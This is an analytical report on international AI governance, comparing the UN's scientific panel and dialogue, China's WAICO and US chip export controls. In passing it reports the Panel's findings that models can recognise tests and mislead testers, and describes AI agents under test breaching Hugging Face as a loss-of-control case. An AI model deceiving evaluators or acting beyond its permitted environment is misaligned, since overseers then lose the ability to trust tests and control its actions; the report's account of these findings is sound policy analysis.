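# The UN, China's World AI Cooperation Organization and US export controls: can AI governance work without both superpowers?

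## What are the three approaches, and what would count as success?

International AI governance is the set of agreements, institutions and national rules that states use to try to influence how people in other countries build and use artificial intelligence. No single treaty or organization covers the field. There are now three approaches: a scientific panel and a recurring meeting of governments at the United Nations, a new organization in Shanghai that China proposed, and a set of American export controls and supply-chain partnerships. The United States opposes the UN approach and has not joined the Chinese one, and China is a main target of the American one.

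Much of the argument is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It is also about compute, the processing power needed to train and run those models. Most of that power comes from specialised chips in data centres.

### The three approaches

The UN works by persuasion. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) consists of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 to report on the evidence. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. All 193 member states, including the United States and China, had a seat at the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The United States, which had voted against appointing the panel, sent a White House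 adviser to speak. Neither body can order anyone to do anything. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence.

China mainly offers assistance. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the agreement to establish it, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. None of them belongs to the G7, the group of large advanced economies. Chinese officials present WAICO as a way for countries to build their own AI capacity rather than an exclusive club. An analysis in Just Security of the AI action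 plan from Shanghai's 2025 conference concluded that China's multilateral message had developed in direct opposition to US export controls.

Those controls are the core of the American approach, which is a collection of national rules and partnerships with no single treaty or organization behind it. The controls work by denying access to technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell, and to whom. Its foreign direct product rule extends those decisions to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The State Department also runs Pax Silica, a partnership on secure supply chains for AI that began in December 2025. It had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands. Partners may get some practical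 help, as the department plans to fund three projects, at between $1 million and $50 million, on a system for tracking and speeding up shipments of chips and minerals, with a pilot in Panama's ports.

The groups overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

### What a signature commits a state to

Kazakhstan's two signatures have different legal effects. When a state signs a treaty, its representative endorses the text. Signing does not usually oblige the state to carry out the treaty, although international law forbids a signatory to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to be bound. A state normally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, a formal act that usually follows domestic approval. In the United States, for example, a president needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. A state that missed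 the signing can accede later, which has the same legal effect as signing and ratifying.

A treaty doesn't bind even the states that have ratified it until it meets the conditions in its entry-into-force clause, which sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify first. Some clauses require only a certain number of ratifications, such as twenty, from any states. Others name particular states, or require ratification by states that together account for a certain share of the activity in question. If a clause names states, each of them can veto the treaty by refusing to ratify. A treaty that needs only a few ratifications from any states can take effect quickly, but it might do so without any of the states whose conduct prompted it.

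WAICO's 29 signatures are part of this process, but Pax Silica's 24 are not, because its founding declaration is nonbinding. Its partners have nothing to ratify and can leave without legal penalty. BIS needs no foreign signatures. Its rules are American law, and foreign companies comply because they depend on American technology or fear American penalties.

### Why the question turns on two states

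Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs and progress of AI, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and the remaining 18% in all other countries combined. The estimate appears in its data collection *Geopolitics of AI* and is based on customs records and figures for domestic production. The UN Panel, which looked only at the 500 largest AI supercomputers, put the US share at roughly 75% and China's at 15%.

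The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two because so many chips have reached China illegally. Epoch's median estimate is that chips smuggled in through 2025 would amount to about a third of the country's total. The shares could also change quickly. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, found that the world's AI compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of all AI compute is less than a year old, so a change in who may buy chips would soon affect the national shares.

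The United States leads China in AI models, and its lead is clearest among the most capable ones. Stanford's index counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global (2026). On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

Government testers have reached similar numbers with their own evaluations. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It then tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, and its cyber ability similar to that of an American model from four months earlier. A British government study,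 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, measured a gap of four to seven months for the same two Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It is unclear whether the gap has kept narrowing. On a different set of cyber tests, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the best public American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. In cyber tests at about the same time, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed the model significantly below the newest frontier systems. Some reports have described the gap between Chinese and American models as almost gone, including Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026),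 which appeared the day after Kimi K3's release, but the coding result covers only one kind of task.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record, and Stanford's figure was 2.7%. A gap of a few percent can still mean a lag of many months. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 scored 152 in December 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from the same month, scored just under 145, about 5% lower. But OpenAI's small model o4-mini had already reached DeepSeek's score in April, so the 5% gap amounted to a lag of eight months.

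About six months is a reasonable estimate of China's lag, though it varies widely by task. If only the United States adopted a strict limit on frontier development, the limit would bind the leading labs, but Chinese labs could reach the same point about half a year later. If every state except the United States adopted one, the most capable models and nearly three-quarters of the compute would fall outside it. An agreement that left out both powers would cover less than a fifth of the compute and, on Epoch's measure, none of the frontier.

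Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies against dozens of strong Chinese labs, which suggests that Beijing would have more firms to control than Washington would. National shares of compute also understate the leverage of some third parties. Stanford HAI notes, for example, that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

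### Five tasks and how to test them

Whether an agreement can work without a superpower depends on its purpose. People who call for international AI governance usually want one or more of five things from it.

| Task | What it involves | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | An account of what AI can do, and what harm it causes, that rival governments accept as a starting point | Governments that disagree about policy rely on the same findings in their own rules or negotiating positions |
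| Common standards | Shared definitions and test methods, so that a result means the same thing everywhere | A developer tests a model once and regulators in several countries accept the result |
| Wider access to AI | Compute, models and skills for countries that have little of their own | A country can run or build systems that it could not before, with resources that the body delivered |
| Verified limits on dangerous development | A ceiling on what developers may train or release, with a means of checking | A frontier developer delays, changes or drops a project because of the limit, and another state can confirm it |
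| Handling of incidents | Warning and joint response when an AI system causes serious harm across borders | After a real incident, the affected governments hear of it through an agreed channel in time to act |

None of these tests requires either superpower to be a member. If they did, they would settle the question by definition. The fourth comes closest because it mentions frontier developers, nearly all of which are currently in the United States and China, though that could change.

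The tests are about results because announcements are easy to make. A report that nobody relies on fails the first test, however good its science. The second test should be applied just as strictly. During the July meetings in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool methods for evaluating models, and European standards bodies have approved a first standard to support the EU's AI Act. Both are steps towards common standards, but neither yet means that a regulator on one side accepts tests done on the other. Some participants in a policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised expected the United States and China to split over standards for AI agents.

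Governments care a great deal about access to AI. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, they were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. But improved access can be hard to attribute to WAICO. Participants in the same policy dialogue observed that Chinese help had so far come more through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, than through diplomatic commitments. If a ministry in a poor country runs a Chinese model it could have downloaded anyway, WAICO deserves no credit. The UN Panel's report also traces the AI divide to a lack of capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as to a lack of access to the technology, so a country could receive plenty of models and still lack that influence.

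Setting limits is the hardest task, and other measures are easily mistaken for limits. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, so the government can examine a model, but the order gives it no power to block the release. Chip controls are harder to classify. They do restrict how much training a country can do, but they apply to harmless and dangerous projects alike, and the restricted country has not agreed to them. They pass the test only if there is evidence that they made frontier developers delay, change or drop projects.

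The incident channel would be for events like the one in July 2026, when internal data and credentials at Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share AI models, were breached during tests of unreleased OpenAI models. A working system would need to define in advance which events count, because reports from different countries are hard to compare without common definitions. Little of this work has been done, though California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has a taxonomy of incidents.

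### Members, rules and behaviour

Debates about these bodies often conflate three achievements: attracting many members, having binding rules, and changing what developers do. The Global Dialogue has the widest possible membership but no binding rules. The chip controls bind companies across much of the world on the authority of one government. Membership can be easy to take on where it carries few duties, which is one reason a state like Kazakhstan can be in two rival groups at once. Participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Several also asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public framework or roadmap.

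A change in behaviour also doesn't always need a treaty or a binding rule. Anthropic and OpenAI made testing agreements with the US government in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI, a US agency, evaluate their models before deployment. No other state is a party to these agreements, so they give foreign governments no right to see the test results.

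## What has the UN built, and what can it do without Washington?

The High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres had convened a year earlier, proposed the UN's two AI bodies in September 2024. One was a scientific panel comparable to the ones that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and the other was a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. That same month, governments promised to create both bodies when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a nonbinding agreement on digital technology. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

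On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which established the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, without a vote. Any member could have requested one, but the United States let the AI resolution pass. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that on the same day the United States requested a vote on a routine text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

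The US position hardened within a month. At a Security Council debate in September, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The US government stayed away from the Dialogue's launch the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the 40 people Guterres had recommended for the Panel. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Fifteen other states, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, backed the EU's statement welcoming the Panel, according to the United Nations'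 *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine backed the statement despite abstaining in the vote. It had abstained because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, whom it accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

### The American objections

Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the United States before the February vote, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the Panel's selection had not been transparent.

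A week later, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as quoted in Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The official text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), also singles out the UN Dialogue as a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear". The administration instead promotes what it calls AI sovereignty, meaning that countries build their own AI systems on American technology. CSIS's analysts concluded that the administration expects to set the world's standards in practice by exporting that technology, and sees international rules as an obstacle.

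Neither UN body has any authority, so the objection about ceding power to them is weak if taken literally. It makes more sense as a worry about influence, because governments without their own experts may copy the Panel's definitions and priorities into law, and American companies would have to follow those laws to sell there. But staying away seems likely to give authoritarian states more influence over the UN's work. China has told the UN that it wants norms to come from international consensus, which would dilute American influence, and CSIS's analysts thought China was ready to fill the space Washington had left.

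### How the Panel works

Guterres's staff ran an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates. Two UN agencies and the UN's technology office reviewed them, Guterres recommended a list of 40, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot serve. The United States and China have two members each. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

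Members serve for three years, and the current term ends on 11 February 2029. They sit in a personal capacity and promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. But the resolution has no rule on what should happen when someone discloses a conflict, and it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. Britain supported the Panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

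The Panel assesses existing research. It produces one report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and can add short briefs on particular subjects. It has no mandate to test AI models itself and no power to demand information.

Governments don't approve the Panel's findings before publication, whereas the member governments of the UN's climate panel go through its summaries for policymakers line by line. Skipping that step saves a great deal of time, and the Panel finished its first report about three months after its first meeting. But it also means that no government has endorsed the text. A delegation that has spent a week arguing over a sentence about climate change finds it hard to dismiss that sentence afterwards, while Washington and Beijing are free to ignore anything this Panel writes.

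Military AI is outside the mandate of both the Panel and the Dialogue. In a June 2025 draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" appeared only in a description of the Global Digital Compact. By July, negotiators had rewritten the draft to limit all activities of both bodies to that domain, and the final text kept the limit. The Panel has interpreted it broadly, excluding even the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where the military is concerned. The UN's scientists therefore cannot assess some of the uses of AI that each superpower most fears from the other.

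### What the Panel has found

When the Panel released its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, its central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report cites evidence that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The Panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Tests of these systems are also becoming less trustworthy, because models can memorize the answers, recognize when they are being tested, and in some cases mislead the tester.

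Policymakers therefore face what the Panel called an evidence dilemma. If they act now, they have little evidence to go on, but if they wait for good evidence, it may come too late to help. The Panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company pledges, and found that few come with any measurement of whether they work.

The Panel's findings on inequality explain much of the interest from developing countries. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The Panel, citing the UN's trade and development agency, reported that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Language is another barrier. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation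 has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The Panel reached no firm conclusion on jobs. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, but Danish data showed almost no effect. The Panel took this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions.

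Most of this was already in the research literature, as the mandate would suggest. The report's new contribution is the broad agreement of 40 experts, including Americans, Chinese and a Russian, though no member has to endorse every point. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, disputed the report's neutrality. He objected that its definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and warned that governments would carry the omission into policy. The criticism of the definition is fair, but it applies less well to the whole report, which, as Salvaggio acknowledges, elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm.

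The Panel's second publication, released on 21 September, was faster and more pointed. It was a brief on the July breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, was capable enough to act on that goal, and operated in an environment that allowed it to. The Panel found that these three conditions had now occurred together in a real system. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find it reassuring that people had managed to stop this incident.

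Two months is quick for a UN body. But the brief analyzed the breach after the fact, so it did not do what the incident task requires, which is to warn other governments while a breach is under way. It is more useful as a shared assessment, but that depends on rival governments relying on it, and there is little sign so far that they do. In Geneva the EU stressed the need for a credible scientific baseline, while the American speaker talked about adoption and economic growth.

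### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

Not every UN member sent a delegation to Geneva. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, counted more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Estimates of total attendance range from just over 3,000 to more than 4,200 people.

Washington sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, in what Tanner and colleagues describe as a working-level role. Xinhua's coverage gave most prominence to Song Haitao, who runs an AI research institute in Shanghai and is one of the Panel's two Chinese members. Song presented the Panel's work on governance. Wang and Chen (2026) reported in a Chinese-language roundup for Xinhua that he also said China was using UN platforms to build AI capacity in developing countries. Panel members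 serve as individuals, and nothing suggests that Song was following instructions. Still, a scientist who praises his own government's policy while presenting the Panel's findings makes it easier for Washington to argue that the Panel is political.

The meeting's formal product is a summary by the co-chairs. The resolution had not asked for a negotiated agreement, and the meeting did not produce one. The co-chairs noted four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that in the first two, participants broadly agreed that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gaining access, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits. Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The UN also launched an online hub of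 AI resources.

Governments agreed much less about rights. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), three legal scholars compared the national statements and found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in those from Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all explicitly called for AI grounded in human rights law. The scholars also found little on where states might deal with risks to peace and security. They thought universal access to AI was the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

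The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, with the Panel's next annual report to consider. This time the new co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Those will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution calls the Dialogue annual but schedules only the first two sessions. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised took this to mean that it has a mandate to meet just once more.

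### What the UN can oblige states to do

Most UN decisions are recommendations. The General Assembly can create a panel, appoint its members and pay for its meetings, but it cannot require a state to regulate AI. Under the UN Charter, states must carry out Security Council decisions, but the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia can each veto them. The veto doesn't apply to procedural matters, so the Council can hold debates on AI even when a veto would block binding action.

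| Route | How states adopt it | Whom it binds | Can the US or China block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | By majority, or without a vote if nobody asks for one | No state, though it can set up UN bodies | No |
| Security Council decision | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | All UN members | Yes |
| Treaty adopted by majority vote | As the negotiating conference decides | States that ratify it | No, but either can stay out |
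| Treaty negotiated by consensus | When no participant objects | States that ratify it | Yes |

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, show how slowly a forum can move when it needs every power's consent. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties include the United States, China and Russia and decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the parties agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to draft a text, and that the parties left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules.

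This looks like a compromise. States that wanted a treaty got a timetable less than half as long as the American one, while the reluctant powers kept the option of a non-binding text and can still object when the text is finished. Consensus kept all the main military powers in the talks, but the pace would be far too slow for frontier AI. At the faster end of the Panel's estimates, the length of task that AI systems can handle doubles at least twice a year.

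States can avoid the wait by negotiating outside this convention. Governments dissatisfied with what it had done about landmines did so in the 1990s and agreed on a ban. Most countries have joined the ban, but the United States, China and Russia have not.

### Money, staff and data

The General Assembly gave the Panel and the Dialogue no new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions. The secretariat said the Panel could not have done its work without money and help from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic group. This is a small group of donors, but it means Washington cannot close the Panel simply by withholding a contribution.

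The indirect threat is larger, because the Panel depends on staff from across the UN system, which has been cutting posts for lack of cash. The United States is supposed to pay 22% of the UN's regular budget, more than any other country, and by early 2026 it owed roughly $2 billion. It also withdrew from the World Health Organization in January 2026 and is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, at the end of December. UNESCO helped to vet the Panel's candidates and lends staff to its secretariat.

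Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions cannot vote in the General Assembly. This rule does not apply in the Security Council, so the United States could lose its vote on the next Panel and still keep its veto.

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. He made AI governance a personal cause and supported both WAICO and the UN's own bodies, so his successor may well give it less attention. The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general on the Security Council's recommendation, which the United States and China can each veto. Any successor therefore needs at least tacit acceptance from both, which puts candidates who want to confront either country over AI at a disadvantage.

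Access to company data may matter more than any of this. The Panel acknowledged that even government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share. The Panel has less access than those governments because it works from existing research, and because most frontier developers are American companies whose testing agreements are with a US agency. A US administration that wanted the Panel to succeed could encourage companies to share more. Companies could also choose to share more themselves, and some have reasons to stay on good terms with the UN. Microsoft and Meta, for example, joined the launch that the US government skipped. Laws elsewhere may help a little. The Panel noted that providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents, but the Panel would see only what regulators publish.

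The UN's strongest asset is the support of developing countries. The Group of 77 and China, whose members can carry almost any vote in the General Assembly, described full inclusion of developing countries in AI governance as "key" when the Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution. The bloc's first priority is building capacity, and at the February vote China urged the Panel to treat that as a core issue too. A UN process that depends on these states will probably spend more time on access than on the dangers of frontier models. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI, but the UN will not have passed the test for wider access until a fund of that kind pays for computing power or training somewhere.

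### Would a later American government join?

One reason to carry on without Washington is how quickly American policy has changed. The first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found an international partnership on AI in 2020. The Biden administration signed a declaration on AI safety at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. CSIS dates the sharp break with this approach to 2025. A government that has reversed itself once could do so again, and a future president would find it easier to join bodies that already had several years of reports and agreed terms than to start new ones. Other countries could use the Panel's work in the meantime.

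Critics argue that talks among countries without frontier AI change little. CSIS's analysts judged that the American rejection "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance", because meaningful global governance is difficult without the country that leads the technology. Participants in a policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantive unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. One participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate the work of other institutions.

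The sceptics are right about limits on dangerous development. Nothing the UN has built could make an American or Chinese company delay a model, and the General Assembly cannot change that. Their argument is much weaker against the Panel, which can publish an assessment without any government's approval. Its two publications so far are at least as blunt about the risks as one could expect from a body appointed by 117 governments, and American opposition did not stop either of them.

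Waiting for a friendlier administration is difficult because the next US president takes office on 20 January 2029, only three weeks before the Panel members' terms end. Both bodies also have to get through the review that begins in late 2027, while the present administration is still in office. The United States cannot veto their renewal in the General Assembly, but other governments will have to decide whether to keep paying for them.

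## What is China's World AI Cooperation Organization?

China voted to appoint the UN Panel, but it has also spent three years working towards its own organization, WAICO. President Xi Jinping set out the principles in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by a European project that follows standard-setting in China, identifies two of them as the groundwork for WAICO: that governments should respect each other's sovereignty over the use of AI, and that countries should develop AI as a global public good, under the UN, so that poorer ones don't fall further behind.

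Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025, at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. According to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*, Japan's Asahi Shimbun saw the proposal as a sign that China was eager to assert itself in setting international rules, while La República saw it as a commitment to multilateralism that would help developing countries. Xi promoted the plan that November at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. By June 2026 the government was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

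Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July. Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, and diplomats based in Beijing signed for the other six, according to the Chinese news site Qianlong (2026). By November, China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, but it did not name the 38th in the statement that Yicai (2026) carried.

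The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government accepted it on 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian state news outlet Vesti (2026). It is unclear whether a third state has followed. Official Chinese statements call all 38 states members, but most have so far only signed the agreement.

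### What the agreement contains

A professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece has published a legal analysis of the agreement (Magliveras, 2026). Article 2 gives WAICO four broad purposes, which are to make human-centred AI available to all, widen cooperation on fair terms, narrow the gap in access, and address AI's risks collectively. Article 3 confines the organization to civilian AI, as the UN resolution does for the Panel and the Dialogue. It also lists WAICO's tasks, which are to match what some members need with what others can supply, help countries build capacity, encourage open-source AI and joint research, and coordinate members' development strategies, rules and technical standards. WAICO is also supposed to promote "convergence" with the UN's work on AI.

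WAICO will have only two main organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council meets in plenary session once a year and elects its own chair, with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution". At least two-thirds of the member states must be present. They try to decide by consensus, but if every effort to reach it fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. Magliveras mentions no veto or weighted votes, so formally the other members could outvote China. They are unlikely to do so often, because the organization will be based in Shanghai and China has the most AI to share.

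WAICO can start easily because its agreement needs few ratifications to enter into force and does not require any particular state to ratify, but it could start with too few members. If it opens with three, two of them will probably be China and Russia, and those two would be enough for a quorum. Magliveras warns that the whole project will be in doubt if the number of ratifications does not then rise substantially.

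WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which sorts its members into ten classes and has an extra class for the least developed countries. The Council can also consider a member's economic development and ability to pay. WAICO may accept contributions from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. Only states can be members, so companies that contribute cannot vote.

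The agreement also allows WAICO to earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", and Magliveras takes this to mean that it may sell services. If WAICO matches governments with technology suppliers while taking money from companies and a share of project income, it would have a reason to favour the suppliers that pay it. The Council can refuse contributions, which offers some protection, but the members have yet to write the financial regulations.

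Any state may apply to join, and the agreement sets no criteria beyond the Council's approval. The Council can give observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organizations, so the United States could attend without joining. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's written notice and still owes whatever it has not paid.

Those contributions are members' clearest duty. In Magliveras's account, members don't have to regulate AI at home, open laboratories to inspectors, report incidents or hold back models. He suggests that WAICO could later adopt legally binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty. That may be possible, but the functions he describes involve coordinating national rules, and China has built the project on respect for national sovereignty. Members that joined on those terms would probably resist being told how to regulate.

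### Who signed

SESEC's list from early August gives the first 37 signatories.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| East and South-East Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | Brunei, Vietnam |
| South and Central Asia | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | |
| Middle East | Oman | Iran |
| North and West Africa | Algeria, Senegal | Togo |
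| Central and East Africa | Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya | Sudan, Tanzania |
| Southern Africa | Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

No G7 country or EU member has signed, and neither has India. Magliveras reports a suggestion that WAICO grew out of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that issued its own statement on AI governance in 2025. India's absence counts against this, because it is the most populous of the five early BRICS members. The other four, Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa, have all signed.

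The 37 states have roughly 40% of the world's population, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that. A Chinese government-linked centre for scientific exchange estimated that they cover nearly half of the world's land and population, which overstates the population share. Their share of AI capability is harder to measure, but SESEC notes that most of them have limited technology of their own.

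Western governments that stay out of WAICO probably do so because they are wary of an organization in which China is the founder, host and strongest member. Magliveras thinks some governments will never join because they already have binding rules, such as the EU's AI Act, but this can't be the main reason, because China has binding AI rules too. He is more convincing when he says that WAICO's promoters are not much concerned with Western states anyway. They are aiming at Asia and Africa, and perhaps Latin America, whose governments have long dominated debate in the UN General Assembly.

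### What China offers

SESEC puts capacity building first among WAICO's three work priorities, ahead of matching supply with demand and supporting the UN. Capacity building includes exchanges on policy, training, joint research and easier access to AI technology. At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi also announced training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions, and a weather-warning system that uses AI. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, described these offers in the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of short comments by three analysts.

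These offers are China's own, and it could have made them without WAICO. Blablová judged that the organization looks mostly like an "institutionalized container" for things China already does with individual countries. Other Chinese institutions are making similar offers separately. During the conference, Fudan University announced a programme for visiting scholars from the global South, according to *World AI Conference*, a report by China's state broadcaster CGTN.

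Even if WAICO is only a channel for Chinese aid, it could be useful. A small country that wants training for its officials now has to negotiate with ministries and companies in a much larger country, and a common organization could save it some of that work. Members could compare what they have received and ask for what others got. They could also ask China to justify a refusal in front of other governments. These benefits will depend on how much of its aid China puts through WAICO, and so far it has not committed to any amount.

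Chinese companies already deliver the open-source part of the offer by releasing many open-weight models. Alicia García Herrero, chief economist for Asia Pacific at the bank Natixis, argued in the CEIAS collection that Beijing wants these models to become the global default, especially where cost matters more than a small gain in performance. She also saw a weakness in the strategy, because developers can't charge much for models that anyone can run, and Chinese AI companies are already cutting each other's margins. Some may lack the money to keep competing, which would leave WAICO's members relying on free models that nobody is obliged to keep releasing.

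Models also need chips to run. China is short of chips, partly because of the American controls, so it can share models more easily than computing power. A country with no data centres gains little from downloading a large model it can't run.

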